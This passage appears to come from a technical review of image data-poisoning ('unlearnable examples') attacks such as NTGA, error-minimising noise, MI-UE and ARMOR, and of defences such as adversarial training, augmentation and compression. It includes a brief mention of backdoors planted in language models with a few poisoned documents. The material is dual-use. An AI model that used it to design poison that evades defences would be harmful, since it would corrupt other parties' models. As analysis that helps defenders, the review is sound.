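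A scraper gets only the noisy pictures, not the noise by itself, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. It fitted 48.0% of the clean pictures, 99.8% of those from the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack and 48.8% of those with autoregressive noise. A linear model therefore fits the autoregressive pictures almost exactly as well as clean ones, yet training on them ruins deep networks. This counterexample doesn't rule out the general idea of an easy pattern, but "easy" has to mean easy for the victim's model to learn, not for a linear one.

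Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained on such data do learn useful features, and that reweighting those features can produce high test accuracy. So the claim that victims learn the pattern instead of the content is also too strong. The networks evidently learn some of the content but still rely on the noise. This is a problem for an archive that wants to keep a scraper from learning anything.

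*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to the idea that the noise is a linear shortcut. Linear models trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures still classified over 30% of clean test pictures correctly, while some deep networks dropped to 10%. If the noise were a linear shortcut, linear models should be affected most.

They propose a different measure, the mutual information between the network's internal features for clean pictures and for poisoned ones, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. Across the attacks they tested, a larger drop in mutual information tended to go with a larger drop in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). This is a useful summary, but it may not explain much. A network that represents clean pictures quite differently from the poisoned ones it trained on will naturally do badly on clean pictures,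 and we still don't know why it learned those features.

### Transformers, small networks and more classes

The same paper has one of the broadest recent tests of transfer. Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack, MI-UE, which trains a surrogate on noisy pictures and adjusts the noise so that the surrogate represents pictures of the same class almost identically. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each victim on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 for the error-minimising, error-maximising and MI-UE noise, and a fully connected network for the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA).

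| Victim | No poison | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | NTGA | Autoregressive | MI-UE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 23.11 | 17.41 | 9.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.16 | 23.57 | 11.66 | 19.01 | 15.28 | 9.98 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.91 | 24.87 | 11.80 | 19.83 | 16.50 | 9.93 |
| Vision transformer | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.21 | 43.55 | 24.16 | 15.51 |
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional network) | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 44.06 | 73.33 | 10.80 |
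| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 44.81 | 62.02 | 14.16 |
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 39.34 | 56.75 | 17.82 |

Every attack severely reduced the accuracy of the three modern convolutional networks, by similar amounts. The transformer held up somewhat better, but even the weakest attack cut its accuracy by more than half.

Autoregressive and error-maximising noise had almost no effect on the small, fully connected networks. This makes sense for autoregressive noise, because a fully connected network doesn't slide small filters over the picture and so can't easily detect the rule. It is therefore an overstatement to say that all of these attacks work on any model. These failures probably don't matter much to an archive, since a scraper who picked a two-layer network would get only 56% accuracy even from clean pictures. MI-UE and error-minimising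 noise, the oldest of the simple methods, worked on every victim in the table.

Having more classes does not seem to protect the victim model. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had 76.65% accuracy after clean training, 2.09% after training on error-minimising noise and 1.17% after MI-UE. On 100 ImageNet classes, where guessing would give 1%, accuracy was 1.26% with error-minimising noise and 1.03% with MI-UE. MI-UE also worked with a smaller perturbation budget, reducing the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy to 10.49% at 4/255. The FUSE noise of Cai and colleagues, also from 2026, had similar success against transformers.

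### Why studies rank the attacks differently

Hapuarachchi and Xiong compared eight attacks on a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. The table lists the test accuracy under each attack next to the logistic regression results, which show how linearly separable the poisoned images are.

| Attack | ResNet-50, accuracy on clean test pictures (%) | Logistic regression, accuracy on its training pictures (%) |
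| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising | 30.76 | 99.98 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 32.21 | 100 |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21 | 98.99 |
| Synthetic | 47.30 | 100 |
| Robust error-minimising | 52.88 | 77.82 |
| NTGA | 55.32 | 99.79 |
| Autoregressive | 57.95 | 48.75 |
| Error-maximising | 76.56 | 76.12 |

Robust error-minimising noise is a later version of error-minimising noise, meant to withstand a particular defence. The four most effective attacks are all almost perfectly separable, which fits the shortcut account, but so is the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, which ranks sixth.

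Error-maximising noise comes last here, though it was the strongest in Fowl and colleagues' original tests and close to the strongest in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A likely cause is the difference in how the victim was trained. Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pretrained network, which already had useful features, and trained it for 30 passes through the data with a step size of 0.001 and no augmentation. Fowl and colleagues trained from random weights for 100 passes, with a larger step size at first. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) found that error-maximising noise does less damage when the victim trains for fewer passes.

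The attacks also used different amounts of noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong took some poisoned datasets from earlier researchers and made others with the published code at its default settings. One-Pixel Shortcut can change its pixel by far more than 8/255. The default autoregressive noise for CIFAR-10 has a length (L2 norm) of 1 per picture, while noise that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a length of 1.7. Their table has one figure per attack and none for clean training, so small gaps, like the one between the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack and autoregressive noise, may not reflect real differences.

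An earlier ranking by Yu and colleagues appears to compare attacks on different victim models. It lists DeepConfuse at 28.77% on a ResNet-18, but Feng and colleagues reported that exact figure for a classifier of their own design. On a ResNet-18, Yuan and Wu measured 41.10% and Fowl and colleagues measured 31.10%. Several other entries in the ranking also match the original papers to the last digit.

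Even with the same attack, dataset and architecture, results vary a lot between papers. The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack left a ResNet-18 with 33.29% accuracy in Yuan and Wu's tests and 23.11% in Zhu and colleagues', while Hapuarachchi and Xiong quote 40.78% from another study. So a ten-point difference between attacks tested in separate papers is weak evidence that one is better. The drop in accuracy from over 90% to below 45% is much larger, and it appears in all of the papers.

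### Is the Neural Tangent attack the only one of its kind?

Hapuarachchi and Xiong conclude that the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack is "the only prevailing black-box clean-label generalization attack" because the other attacks use models chosen in advance, which may make their noise transfer less well.

They contradict this in their appendix, where they note that synthetic noise and One-Pixel Shortcut involve no surrogate. They define a black-box attacker as one with no information about the targeted model, and someone who generates random blocks of colour from a list of labels clearly fits. Attackers who use autoregressive noise or CUDA fit for the same reason. The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, however, does start from a model chosen in advance.

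Someone who classifies attacks by design could exclude error-minimising and error-maximising noise, because both use an ordinary surrogate. But Fowl and colleagues explicitly assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, and their noise did more damage to unfamiliar convolutional networks than Yuan and Wu's did.

The statement might have been defensible in early 2021 under a narrow definition, but by 2026 it was wrong under any definition that includes the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack itself. An archive that controls all of the scraper's data can choose from at least six black-box attacks, and the fastest takes three seconds on an ordinary processor.

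## What happens when the attacker controls only part of the data?

A scraper who mixes in some clean pictures can usually still train a good classifier. When Huang and colleagues left a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures free of error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 86.85%, up from 19.93% with noise on every picture.

### Why clean pictures weaken the shortcut

Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 training pictures carry noise that predicts their labels, and the network has learned to recognise only the noise. It is almost certain of the labels of those 40,000 pictures, so their loss is close to zero. The other 10,000 contain no noise, so the best this network can do is give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of about 2.3 per picture.

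The average loss over the whole training set is then about 0.46, and nearly all of it comes from the clean pictures. They also supply most of the gradient, so training keeps changing the weights until the network can classify them too. The network does this largely by learning what frogs and trucks look like.

The network may still recognise the noise. But test pictures have no noise, so it has to classify them by their content, as it learned to do with the clean training pictures.

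### Damage, or just no help?

The poison may not account for all of the fall in accuracy from 94.95% to 86.85%. Only 10,000 of the pictures are clean, and a network trained on fewer pictures does worse anyway. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to train the same network on the clean pictures alone. If the mixture gives lower accuracy than that, the poison damaged the model. If the accuracies are about equal, the poisoned pictures neither helped nor harmed the model.

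Huang and colleagues ran this control for error-minimising noise, and Fowl and colleagues ran it for error-maximising noise. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Share of pictures poisoned | Error-minimising: clean portion only | Error-minimising: mixture | Error-maximising: clean portion only | Error-maximising: mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | 93.90 | 93.65 |
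| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.48 | 92.20 |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | – | – |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.90 | 88.23 |
| 90% | – | – | 82.30 | 85.34 |

Keeping the pictures poisoned with error-minimising noise did not lower accuracy at any of these rates. The scraper was slightly better off keeping them than discarding them, though they helped much less than clean pictures would have. At a rate of 80%, the 40,000 poisoned pictures raised accuracy by 2.55 points, while 40,000 clean ones would have raised it by 10.65.

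Error-maximising noise slightly lowered the victim's accuracy when at least half of the pictures were clean. The drop was about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and 1.6 points on ImageNet when half of the pictures were poisoned. When only a tenth of the pictures were clean, adding the poisoned ones raised accuracy by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues write that poisoned data does not significantly improve on the clean data alone, but the CIFAR-10 gain is far larger than their reported uncertainty of about 0.1 points.

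*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) repeats the comparison with a newer kind of noise and again finds that training on the mixture gives similar accuracy to training on the clean portion alone.

Yuan and Wu also poisoned varying shares of CIFAR-10, then trained a fully connected network and a DenseNet-121 on the mixtures. Their Neural Tangent Generalization Attack consistently did better than DeepConfuse and the Return Favor Attack, but accuracy did not fall much because the models could learn from the clean images. They concluded that it is "very challenging" to design a strong generalization attack that is both invisible and effective at a low poisoning rate.

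They add that their results would encourage a scraper to discard the poisoned pictures, which may be good enough for the owner. The experiment as they present it doesn't support this claim, because they compared the attacks only with each other and not with a network trained on the clean portion alone. With error-minimising noise, the scraper would have done slightly worse by discarding the poisoned pictures.

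A saboteur who wants to ruin the model would have failed, but the archive might still be satisfied, since the scraper would gain much less from its altered photographs than from the originals.

### Owning all the pictures of one class

Noise added to only a small share of the training set can still work as a shortcut if the network has no clean pictures of the same class to learn from. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise only to the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, which make up a tenth of the training set. With class-wise noise, the network misclassified almost all clean test pictures of birds, while its performance on the other nine classes hardly changed.

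They then tried this on a face-recognition dataset with 10,575 people, adding noise to the photographs of 50 of them. The trained network recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% to 8% with error-maximising noise. In both experiments, the attacker controlled every training photograph of the targeted people, who made up less than 0.5% of the people in the dataset.

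An archive with the only photographs of a rare bird could probably keep a classifier from recognising that species, no matter how many other pictures the scraper had. The classifier's overall accuracy would barely change.

This protection is limited to classification. Huang and colleagues also used the partly poisoned network to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Because the network had learned general facial features from the other 10,525 people, it still did this well for the 50 protected people, though less well than for the others.

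### Real damage from a few percent

An attacker trying to degrade a model usually has to leave the victim's clean data in place and add to it. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that practical generalization attacks on deep networks were still an open problem, and called control over most of the training set a very demanding assumption.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu let the attacker add poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean training set, or 2.9% of the combined set. All the clean images stay in the training set, so any drop in accuracy comes from the poisoned ones.

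The TGDA attack (total gradient descent ascent) trains a network that takes a picture and its label and returns a poisoned picture. The attacker repeatedly trains a copy of the victim for 20 steps, then updates the poisoning network once using an approximate hypergradient. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this took 162 hours on eight graphics processors and lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. At the same poisoning rate, an adapted version of MetaPoison lowered accuracy by 2.05 points, error-minimising noise by 0.19 and flipped labels by 0.16.

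The attack kept the correct labels but did not explicitly limit changes to the pixels. Poison made for neural networks looked much like ordinary pictures, while poison made for logistic regression was visibly different. The attacker also had to know the victim's architecture, training procedure and training data.

They relaxed part of this assumption on MNIST. Poison designed on a convolutional network lowered a fully connected victim's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison designed on the victim's own architecture (1.50). But poison designed on logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, compared with 1.11 for poison designed on a convolutional network. A well-chosen surrogate was therefore almost as effective as the victim's own architecture, although the attack did little damage in either case.

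Earlier attacks may have seemed more effective partly because they were tested on small training sets. When Lu, Kamath and Yu kept the poisoning rate at 3% and enlarged the training set, two older attacks became weaker. One was the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which took 2,153 hours on the full MNIST training set and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points.

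### How much poison it takes to reach given weights

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether better optimisation would help or whether low rates impose a limit of their own. They first pick bad weights w for the victim, then look for poison that would make training stop there. Let r be the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Training can settle at w only if the gradients there cancel:

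average gradient on clean data + r × average gradient on poison = 0.

In two-class logistic regression, each poisoned example can contribute only so much to this sum. Let s be the score that the model gives to an example's own label, positive if the model gets the example right. If all the weights grew in proportion, the example's loss would change at the rate

−s / (1 + eˢ),

which never falls below about −0.28, whatever the picture. If the model is confidently right about an example, it has almost no gradient, and if the model is wrong, the example pushes the other way. Write c for the same rate averaged over the clean data. The poison can cancel it only if

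r ≥ c / 0.28.

With c = 0.14, the attacker needs one poisoned example for every two clean ones, or a third of the mixture. If c is zero or negative, this condition sets no minimum. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single extreme example can influence the fit as much as the attacker likes.

Lu and colleagues chose a set of bad weights for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two-class formula puts the threshold for reaching those weights at 1.29 poisoned pictures per clean one, or 56% of the mixture. They find this formula the better guide in practice, but the minimum they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, or roughly one poisoned picture for every three clean ones. The proof allows the attacker to use any pictures and labels, so requiring clean labels and limiting the perturbation can only make those weights harder to reach.

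An attack can do harm without reaching the chosen weights. Lu and colleagues' Gradient Canceling attack, which tries to satisfy the cancellation equation, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points at r = 3%, 16.40 at 10% and 18.33 at 100%. Overwriting the weights directly would have lowered it by 21.69 points, so the attack did more than half as much damage with only 3% added poison, far below the threshold.

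The threshold also depends on which bad weights the attacker picks. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression model makes it less confident but doesn't change its accuracy. On MNIST, this lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage at r = 3% rose from 22.97 points to 44.11. So the theory sets a minimum rate only for reaching particular weights, not for doing damage.

These drops overstate what an attacker limited to ordinary image files could do. The attack kept the labels, but the MNIST results come from a version that let pixel values leave the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the damage at r = 3% fell from 9.55 points to 5.87 for a convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for a fully connected one. This may help explain why the strongest earlier attack did less than one point of damage in Engstrom and colleagues' tests, where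 pixel values had to be valid. The attacker also needs the architecture and the clean training data, which Lu and colleagues admit may not be realistic.

Some later attacks do more damage, but with similar caveats. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) covers victims that train only a linear classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-50. At r = 3%, two versions of the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21.5 and 33.5 points. But some of the poisoned images had abnormally large values, and after the researchers removed those, the drops shrank to about 7 points.

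*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the attacker looks for data whose gradients mimic harmful ones. A picture's gradient depends on the network's current weights, so the attacker must know a lot about the training run to copy a harmful gradient closely. Engstrom and colleagues' attack also relied on this knowledge and on the freedom to change labels.

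### Why integrity attacks need less

Integrity attacks often succeed at low poisoning rates. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training set, made the classifier mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. The 48 false labels covered about a sixth of the trucks, so the attacker controlled much more of the relevant class than 0.5%.

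A backdoor attacker also benefits because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the network can learn the trigger from the poisoned examples and everything else from the clean ones without conflict. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors that worked at least 96.7% of the time on two image datasets, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.3 points. In the same study, label flipping visibly lowered ordinary accuracy.

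Clean-label backdoors can work at low poisoning rates too, but not on every dataset. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), one attack succeeded almost every time on film reviews at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it succeeded only about 60% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. Accuracy on clean text stayed at around 90% throughout.

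Researchers found in 2025 that roughly the same number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model regardless of how much clean data it trains on. This doesn't apply to generalization attacks, because the model learns from every additional clean example what the attacker wants to keep it from learning.

The noise in a partly poisoned training set may work like a trigger. The network can learn to associate the noise with a label, but this does no harm unless someone also adds the noise to test pictures, which the archive, unlike a backdoor attacker, can't do.

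### What full control buys

An attacker who controls all of the data doesn't need most of the knowledge that an attacker who controls 3% of it needs. The table compares attacks that don't change labels, all against a ResNet-18 that reaches 94.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without poison.

| Attack | Share of the mixture poisoned | What the attacker has to know | Limit on pixel changes | Accuracy (%) |
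| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | Pictures and labels | 8/255 | 19.93 |
| Error-minimising noise | 2.9% | Pictures and labels | 8/255 | 94.76 |
| TGDA | 2.9% | Architecture, training procedure, clean training data | No explicit limit | 89.41 |
| Gradient Canceling | 2.9% | Architecture, clean training data | No perturbation budget | 81.22 |

The difference follows from the cancellation equation. At a low poisoning rate, the poison has to offset the gradient of the clean data, which depends on both the data and the network, so the attacker has to know or guess both. When the attacker controls all the data, there is no clean data, and the first term of the equation disappears. Training can then settle at any weights that fit the poisoned pictures, including weights that rely on a shortcut.

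However, the archive's share of the training set depends on how many pictures the scraper collects elsewhere. The scraper may not need many of those to train an accurate model. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, a model reached 85% accuracy when only 5,000 of its 50,000 training pictures were clean.

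## What if the victim trains differently from what the attacker assumed?

Once the archive has published its photographs, the scraper can choose any training procedure and try another if the first one fails. For generalization attacks, the training procedure can matter much more than the architecture.

In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned with the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA). Without augmentation, the victims' accuracy ranged from 20.55% to 42.13%. With DeepAA, an augmentation method that searches for a good mix of crops, rotations, colour changes and similar operations, it ranged from 80.91% to 90.71%. DeepAA raised every victim's accuracy by at least 47 points, whereas the architectures differed by at most 22 points without augmentation.

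People use DeepAA to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a scraper could defeat the attack without knowing the pictures were poisoned. Milder augmentation may not be enough, since Yuan and Wu's ResNet-18 was trained with some and its accuracy still fell to 33.29%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a standard defence against evasion attacks. For each batch of pictures, the victim:

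1. looks for the small change to each picture that most increases the network's loss, usually by taking a few gradient steps,
2. adds that change to the picture, and
3. trains the network to give the changed picture its correct label.

The radius is the largest change allowed in the first step. A network trained this way can't rely on any pattern that a change of that size would hide.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that this also helps against clean-label poison. If the attacker changed each colour value by at most 8/255, the original picture is within 8/255 of the published one. A victim with a radius of 8/255 therefore trains against a set of possible pictures that includes the original, so

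loss on the original pictures ≤ worst-case loss on the published pictures.

The victim limits the left-hand side by reducing the right-hand side. The guarantee no longer applies if the radius is smaller than the attacker's budget, and it may be too loose to be useful if the radius is larger.

Tao and colleagues also study a simple two-class problem. One strong feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and many weak features average +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 20,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 96% of the time.

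An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can move the average of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero. The best classifier for the poisoned data is then right on only 28% of clean examples. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 would make a linear classifier rely only on the strong feature, for 84% accuracy. It would give the same accuracy if the training data were clean, so the missing 12 points come from the defence rather than the poison. A radius of 0.01, half the attacker's budget, would be enough here because the poisoned averages are 0.01 from zero.

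Adversarial training with a radius of half the poisoning budget is also enough to defend against several real attacks. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and trained ResNet-18 victims with different radii. The table shows the victims' percentage accuracy on clean test pictures. The last column gives the results for their own robust error-minimising noise, which they designed for a victim with a radius of 4/255.

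| Victim's radius | No poison | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | NTGA | Robust error-minimising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 | 48.16 |

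At 4/255, the three older attacks lower accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The defence lowers accuracy on clean data by about 5 points. It also makes training take roughly eleven times as long, because each batch needs ten gradient steps to find the worst change. The scraper needs only a rough idea of the attacker's budget and can try several radii if it has some clean pictures to test on.

Adversarial training also makes poisoned pictures worth keeping. Fu and colleagues poisoned 80% of the training set with NTGA and trained the victim adversarially with a radius of 2/255. The victim reached 91.74% accuracy, compared with 83.37% when trained on only the clean 20% and 92.37% when all the pictures were clean. The archive's altered photographs would have been nearly as useful to this scraper as the originals.

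Hapuarachchi and Xiong ran a similar test in 2026 on a different network, VGG19, with a radius of 4/255. They report a usual accuracy of about 85% on clean data. Four attacks had almost no effect, as the victim reached 83.41% after training on NTGA pictures, 84.91% on DeepConfuse, 85.11% on error-maximising noise and 85.84% on synthetic noise. Accuracy fell to 79.94% with autoregressive noise, 72.41% with error-minimising noise and 51.09% with robust error-minimising noise. The result for error-minimising noise may be specific to their setup, since a similar network, VGG16, reached 86.48% in Fu and colleagues' test at the same radius.

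One-Pixel Shortcut left the VGG19 with 12.20% accuracy. The change to its single pixel is too large for adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 to cancel, so the proof by Tao and colleagues doesn't apply. But a scraper who noticed the trick could presumably repair the images by overwriting about ten pixel positions, one for each class.

### Cleaning the pictures first

A scraper can also process the pictures before training. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include much of the noise. Converting pictures to grayscale removes patterns that exist only in the differences between colours. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) tested such compression against 12 attacks and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average.

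According to *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), JPEG compression works against fine-grained noise, and converting images to grayscale works against smooth noise. NTGA noise can be either, depending on which point in training the attacker targets, so a scraper might have to try both methods.

Stronger compression also damages the pictures. In *When Priors Backfire*, a pretrained ResNet-18 had 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Compressing the training pictures lowered this to 82.64% at JPEG quality 90, 80.03% at quality 50 and 73.95% at quality 10.

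Other transformations also work. Hapuarachchi and Xiong summarise earlier research in which they and others defeated the NTGA and several related attacks by adding transformed copies of the pictures to the training set. They blurred the copies, manipulated the colour channels, or replaced each pixel with the darkest or brightest value nearby. The scraper doesn't need to know any details of the poison to do this, but training on the larger set takes longer.

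A more targeted method is possible because a linear model can recognise NTGA noise. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a linear model to find the patterns that predict the labels, then removed them from the pictures. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on NTGA data from 40.78% to 82.21%. With one pattern per class, the scraper removes only ten directions out of 3,072, so clean pictures should lose little. The method depends on the noise being linearly separable, so it probably does little against autoregressive noise.

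A scraper can also redraw the pictures with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie's AVATAR adds random noise to drown out the poison, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove both. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that it works against NTGA, error-minimising and error-maximising noise, and better than common augmentations such as mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. A later method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a picture, and its developers report better results than AVATAR. The scraper doesn't need to know how the attacker made the poison, but needs a suitable generative model. Redrawing may also remove some genuine detail.

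The table compares countermeasures on ResNet-18 victims. Each pair of figures shows percentage accuracy without and with the countermeasure. Feature distillation is a modified form of JPEG compression.

| Countermeasure | Trained on NTGA pictures | Trained on clean pictures | What the scraper must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, radius 4/255 (Fu and colleagues) | 16.27 → 88.96 | 94.66 → 89.51 | Roughly how large the perturbations are |
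| DeepAA (Gong and colleagues) | 33.88 → 90.71 | 94.09 → 94.49 | Nothing about the poison |
| Feature distillation (Gong and colleagues) | 33.88 → 81.58 | 94.09 → 92.91 | Nothing about the poison |
| Mixup (Gong and colleagues) | 33.88 → 44.66 | 94.09 → 95.03 | Nothing about the poison |
| Removing linear patterns (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | 40.78 → 82.21 | – | That a linear model can recognise the noise |

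DeepAA looks like the best choice of augmentation, since it restores the most accuracy without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. Mixup barely helps, so the kind of augmentation matters a lot.

### Changing how the model learns

A victim who scrapes poisoned pictures may start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. *When Priors Backfire* retrained every layer of ImageNet-pretrained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. A ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy when the poison was error-minimising noise, 74.46% with the robust version of that noise and 82.72% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples, compared with 84.10% when trained on clean pictures. Training from scratch on the same three kinds of poison gave between 10% and 17%.

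The pretrained network already has features that distinguish animals from vehicles, so the noise is no longer so much easier to learn than the content. Accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. The scraper doesn't need to know anything about the poison, but this method gave lower accuracy on clean pictures than the roughly 94% a ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from scratch. Pretrained transformers did better and kept over 90% accuracy on Transferable Unlearnable Examples.

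Contrastive learning is a bigger change, because the network first learns without labels. It learns to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly and copies of different pictures differently, so a noise pattern that all frog pictures share is little help in telling one frog picture from another. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite tests in which error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise and the NTGA all failed against contrastive learning. Later attacks target contrastive learning, but the attacker has to plan for it.

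Hapuarachchi and Xiong also report that ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, can learn from such data "with slight modifications". The scraper has to do extra training, though the models need not be large. The need for modifications suggests that a vote among ordinary victim models is not enough, as we would expect if they have all learned the same shortcut.

### Poison designed to survive

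Fu and colleagues' robust error-minimising noise is a reply to adversarial training. Write A for the changes that the victim adds to the pictures during training, and ρ for the radius. The attacker's problem becomes:

minimise, over w and P, the largest value of T(w, P + A) for any A between −ρ and ρ.

The attacker now has to guess ρ, the limit on the victim's perturbation A, and the guess must be smaller than ε, the limit on the attacker's noise P. Otherwise the victim could choose A = −P, which restores the original pictures, so the noise could never push the worst-case loss below the loss on clean data.

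A wrong guess weakens the noise. Noise designed for a radius of 2/255 left a ResNet-18 with 25.41% accuracy when the victim used that radius, but 75.14% when the victim used 4/255. The attacker also has to plan for ordinary augmentation. Fu and colleagues averaged over random transformations while designing the noise, and without this step accuracy rose from 25.41% to 91.69%.

The noise also transferred less reliably. Fu and colleagues designed it on a ResNet-18 for an adversarial training radius of 4/255, then tested it on other networks trained with the same radius. After training on the poisoned data, a ResNet-50 had 40.65% accuracy, a VGG16 had 65.23%, and a DenseNet-121 had 81.48%, almost the same as the 83.27% it reached when trained on clean pictures. They suspect that the DenseNet is poorly suited to adversarial training, but it was still much more accurate than the other networks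 after training on the poisoned data. An attacker who plans for adversarial training may therefore have to consider the victim's architecture again.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) trains the noise against random changes instead of worst-case ones, which takes less computation, and attributes most of the noise's robustness to the surrogate. The attacker still assumes that the victim's changes will be small. Zhu and colleagues, who designed the MI-UE attack, wrote in 2026 that both kinds of robust noise work only when the victim's radius is less than half the poison budget. In one of their adversarial-training tests, MI-UE left the victim with 45.55% accuracy, which is serious damage but much less than it does against ordinary training, where accuracy falls to about 10%.

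*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training and calls the model largely unusable because this is 21.5 points below training on the original pictures. But the poison probably caused only part of that drop. The implied clean accuracy of 96% is typical of ordinary training, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data too.

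ARMOR, an attack by Gong and colleagues, is designed to counter augmentation. The attacker doesn't know which augmentation the victim will use, but assumes it will resemble a standard list of operations, including rotation, cropping and changes in brightness. For each class, the attacker picks the operation that gives pictures whose gradients best match those of the unaugmented pictures, then designs error-minimising noise on pictures augmented with that operation. The surrogate model has an added module that relates distant parts of a picture to each other.

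A ResNet-18 trained with DeepAA augmentation reached 28.84% accuracy when its training images were protected by ARMOR, compared with 43.25% for robust error-minimising noise and 56.05% for ordinary error-minimising noise. However, the victim's DeepAA searched the same list of operations that the attacker used, which made this main test easier for ARMOR. ARMOR also kept accuracy between 16% and 23% under four other augmentations, including mixup, which isn't on that list.

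The face-recognition results also seem to depend on a larger perturbation budget. A victim using DeepAA reached 23.10% accuracy when trained on ARMOR faces with a budget of 16/255, but 70.68% with a budget of 8/255. Gong and colleagues call ARMOR robust to adversarial training, but the largest adversarial-training radius they list is 2/255, a quarter of the usual poison budget of 8/255. At that radius, ARMOR left a ResNet-18 with 34.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly worse for the attacker than the 31.47% from robust error-minimising noise. These tests don't show whether ARMOR still works at 4/255, where most other poison fails.

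*When Priors Backfire* proposes an attack called BAIT for victims that start from a pretrained model. The attacker starts with a pretrained surrogate and trains it on images that carry the noise for their own class. The attacker then adds truck noise to a frog image, for example, and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the image as a truck. To do this, the noise has to override what the surrogate learned about frogs in pretraining. A pretrained surrogate alone is not enough, since ordinary error-minimising noise designed on one still left the victim with 59.84% accuracy.

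BAIT lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. When the victim had been pretrained on different data from the surrogate, in this case CIFAR-100, accuracy was still only 20.58%, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact starting network. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 27.48%, but at quality 10 it rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean pictures at the same quality. This is good evidence that the attack withstands moderate compression and fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't include adversarial training.

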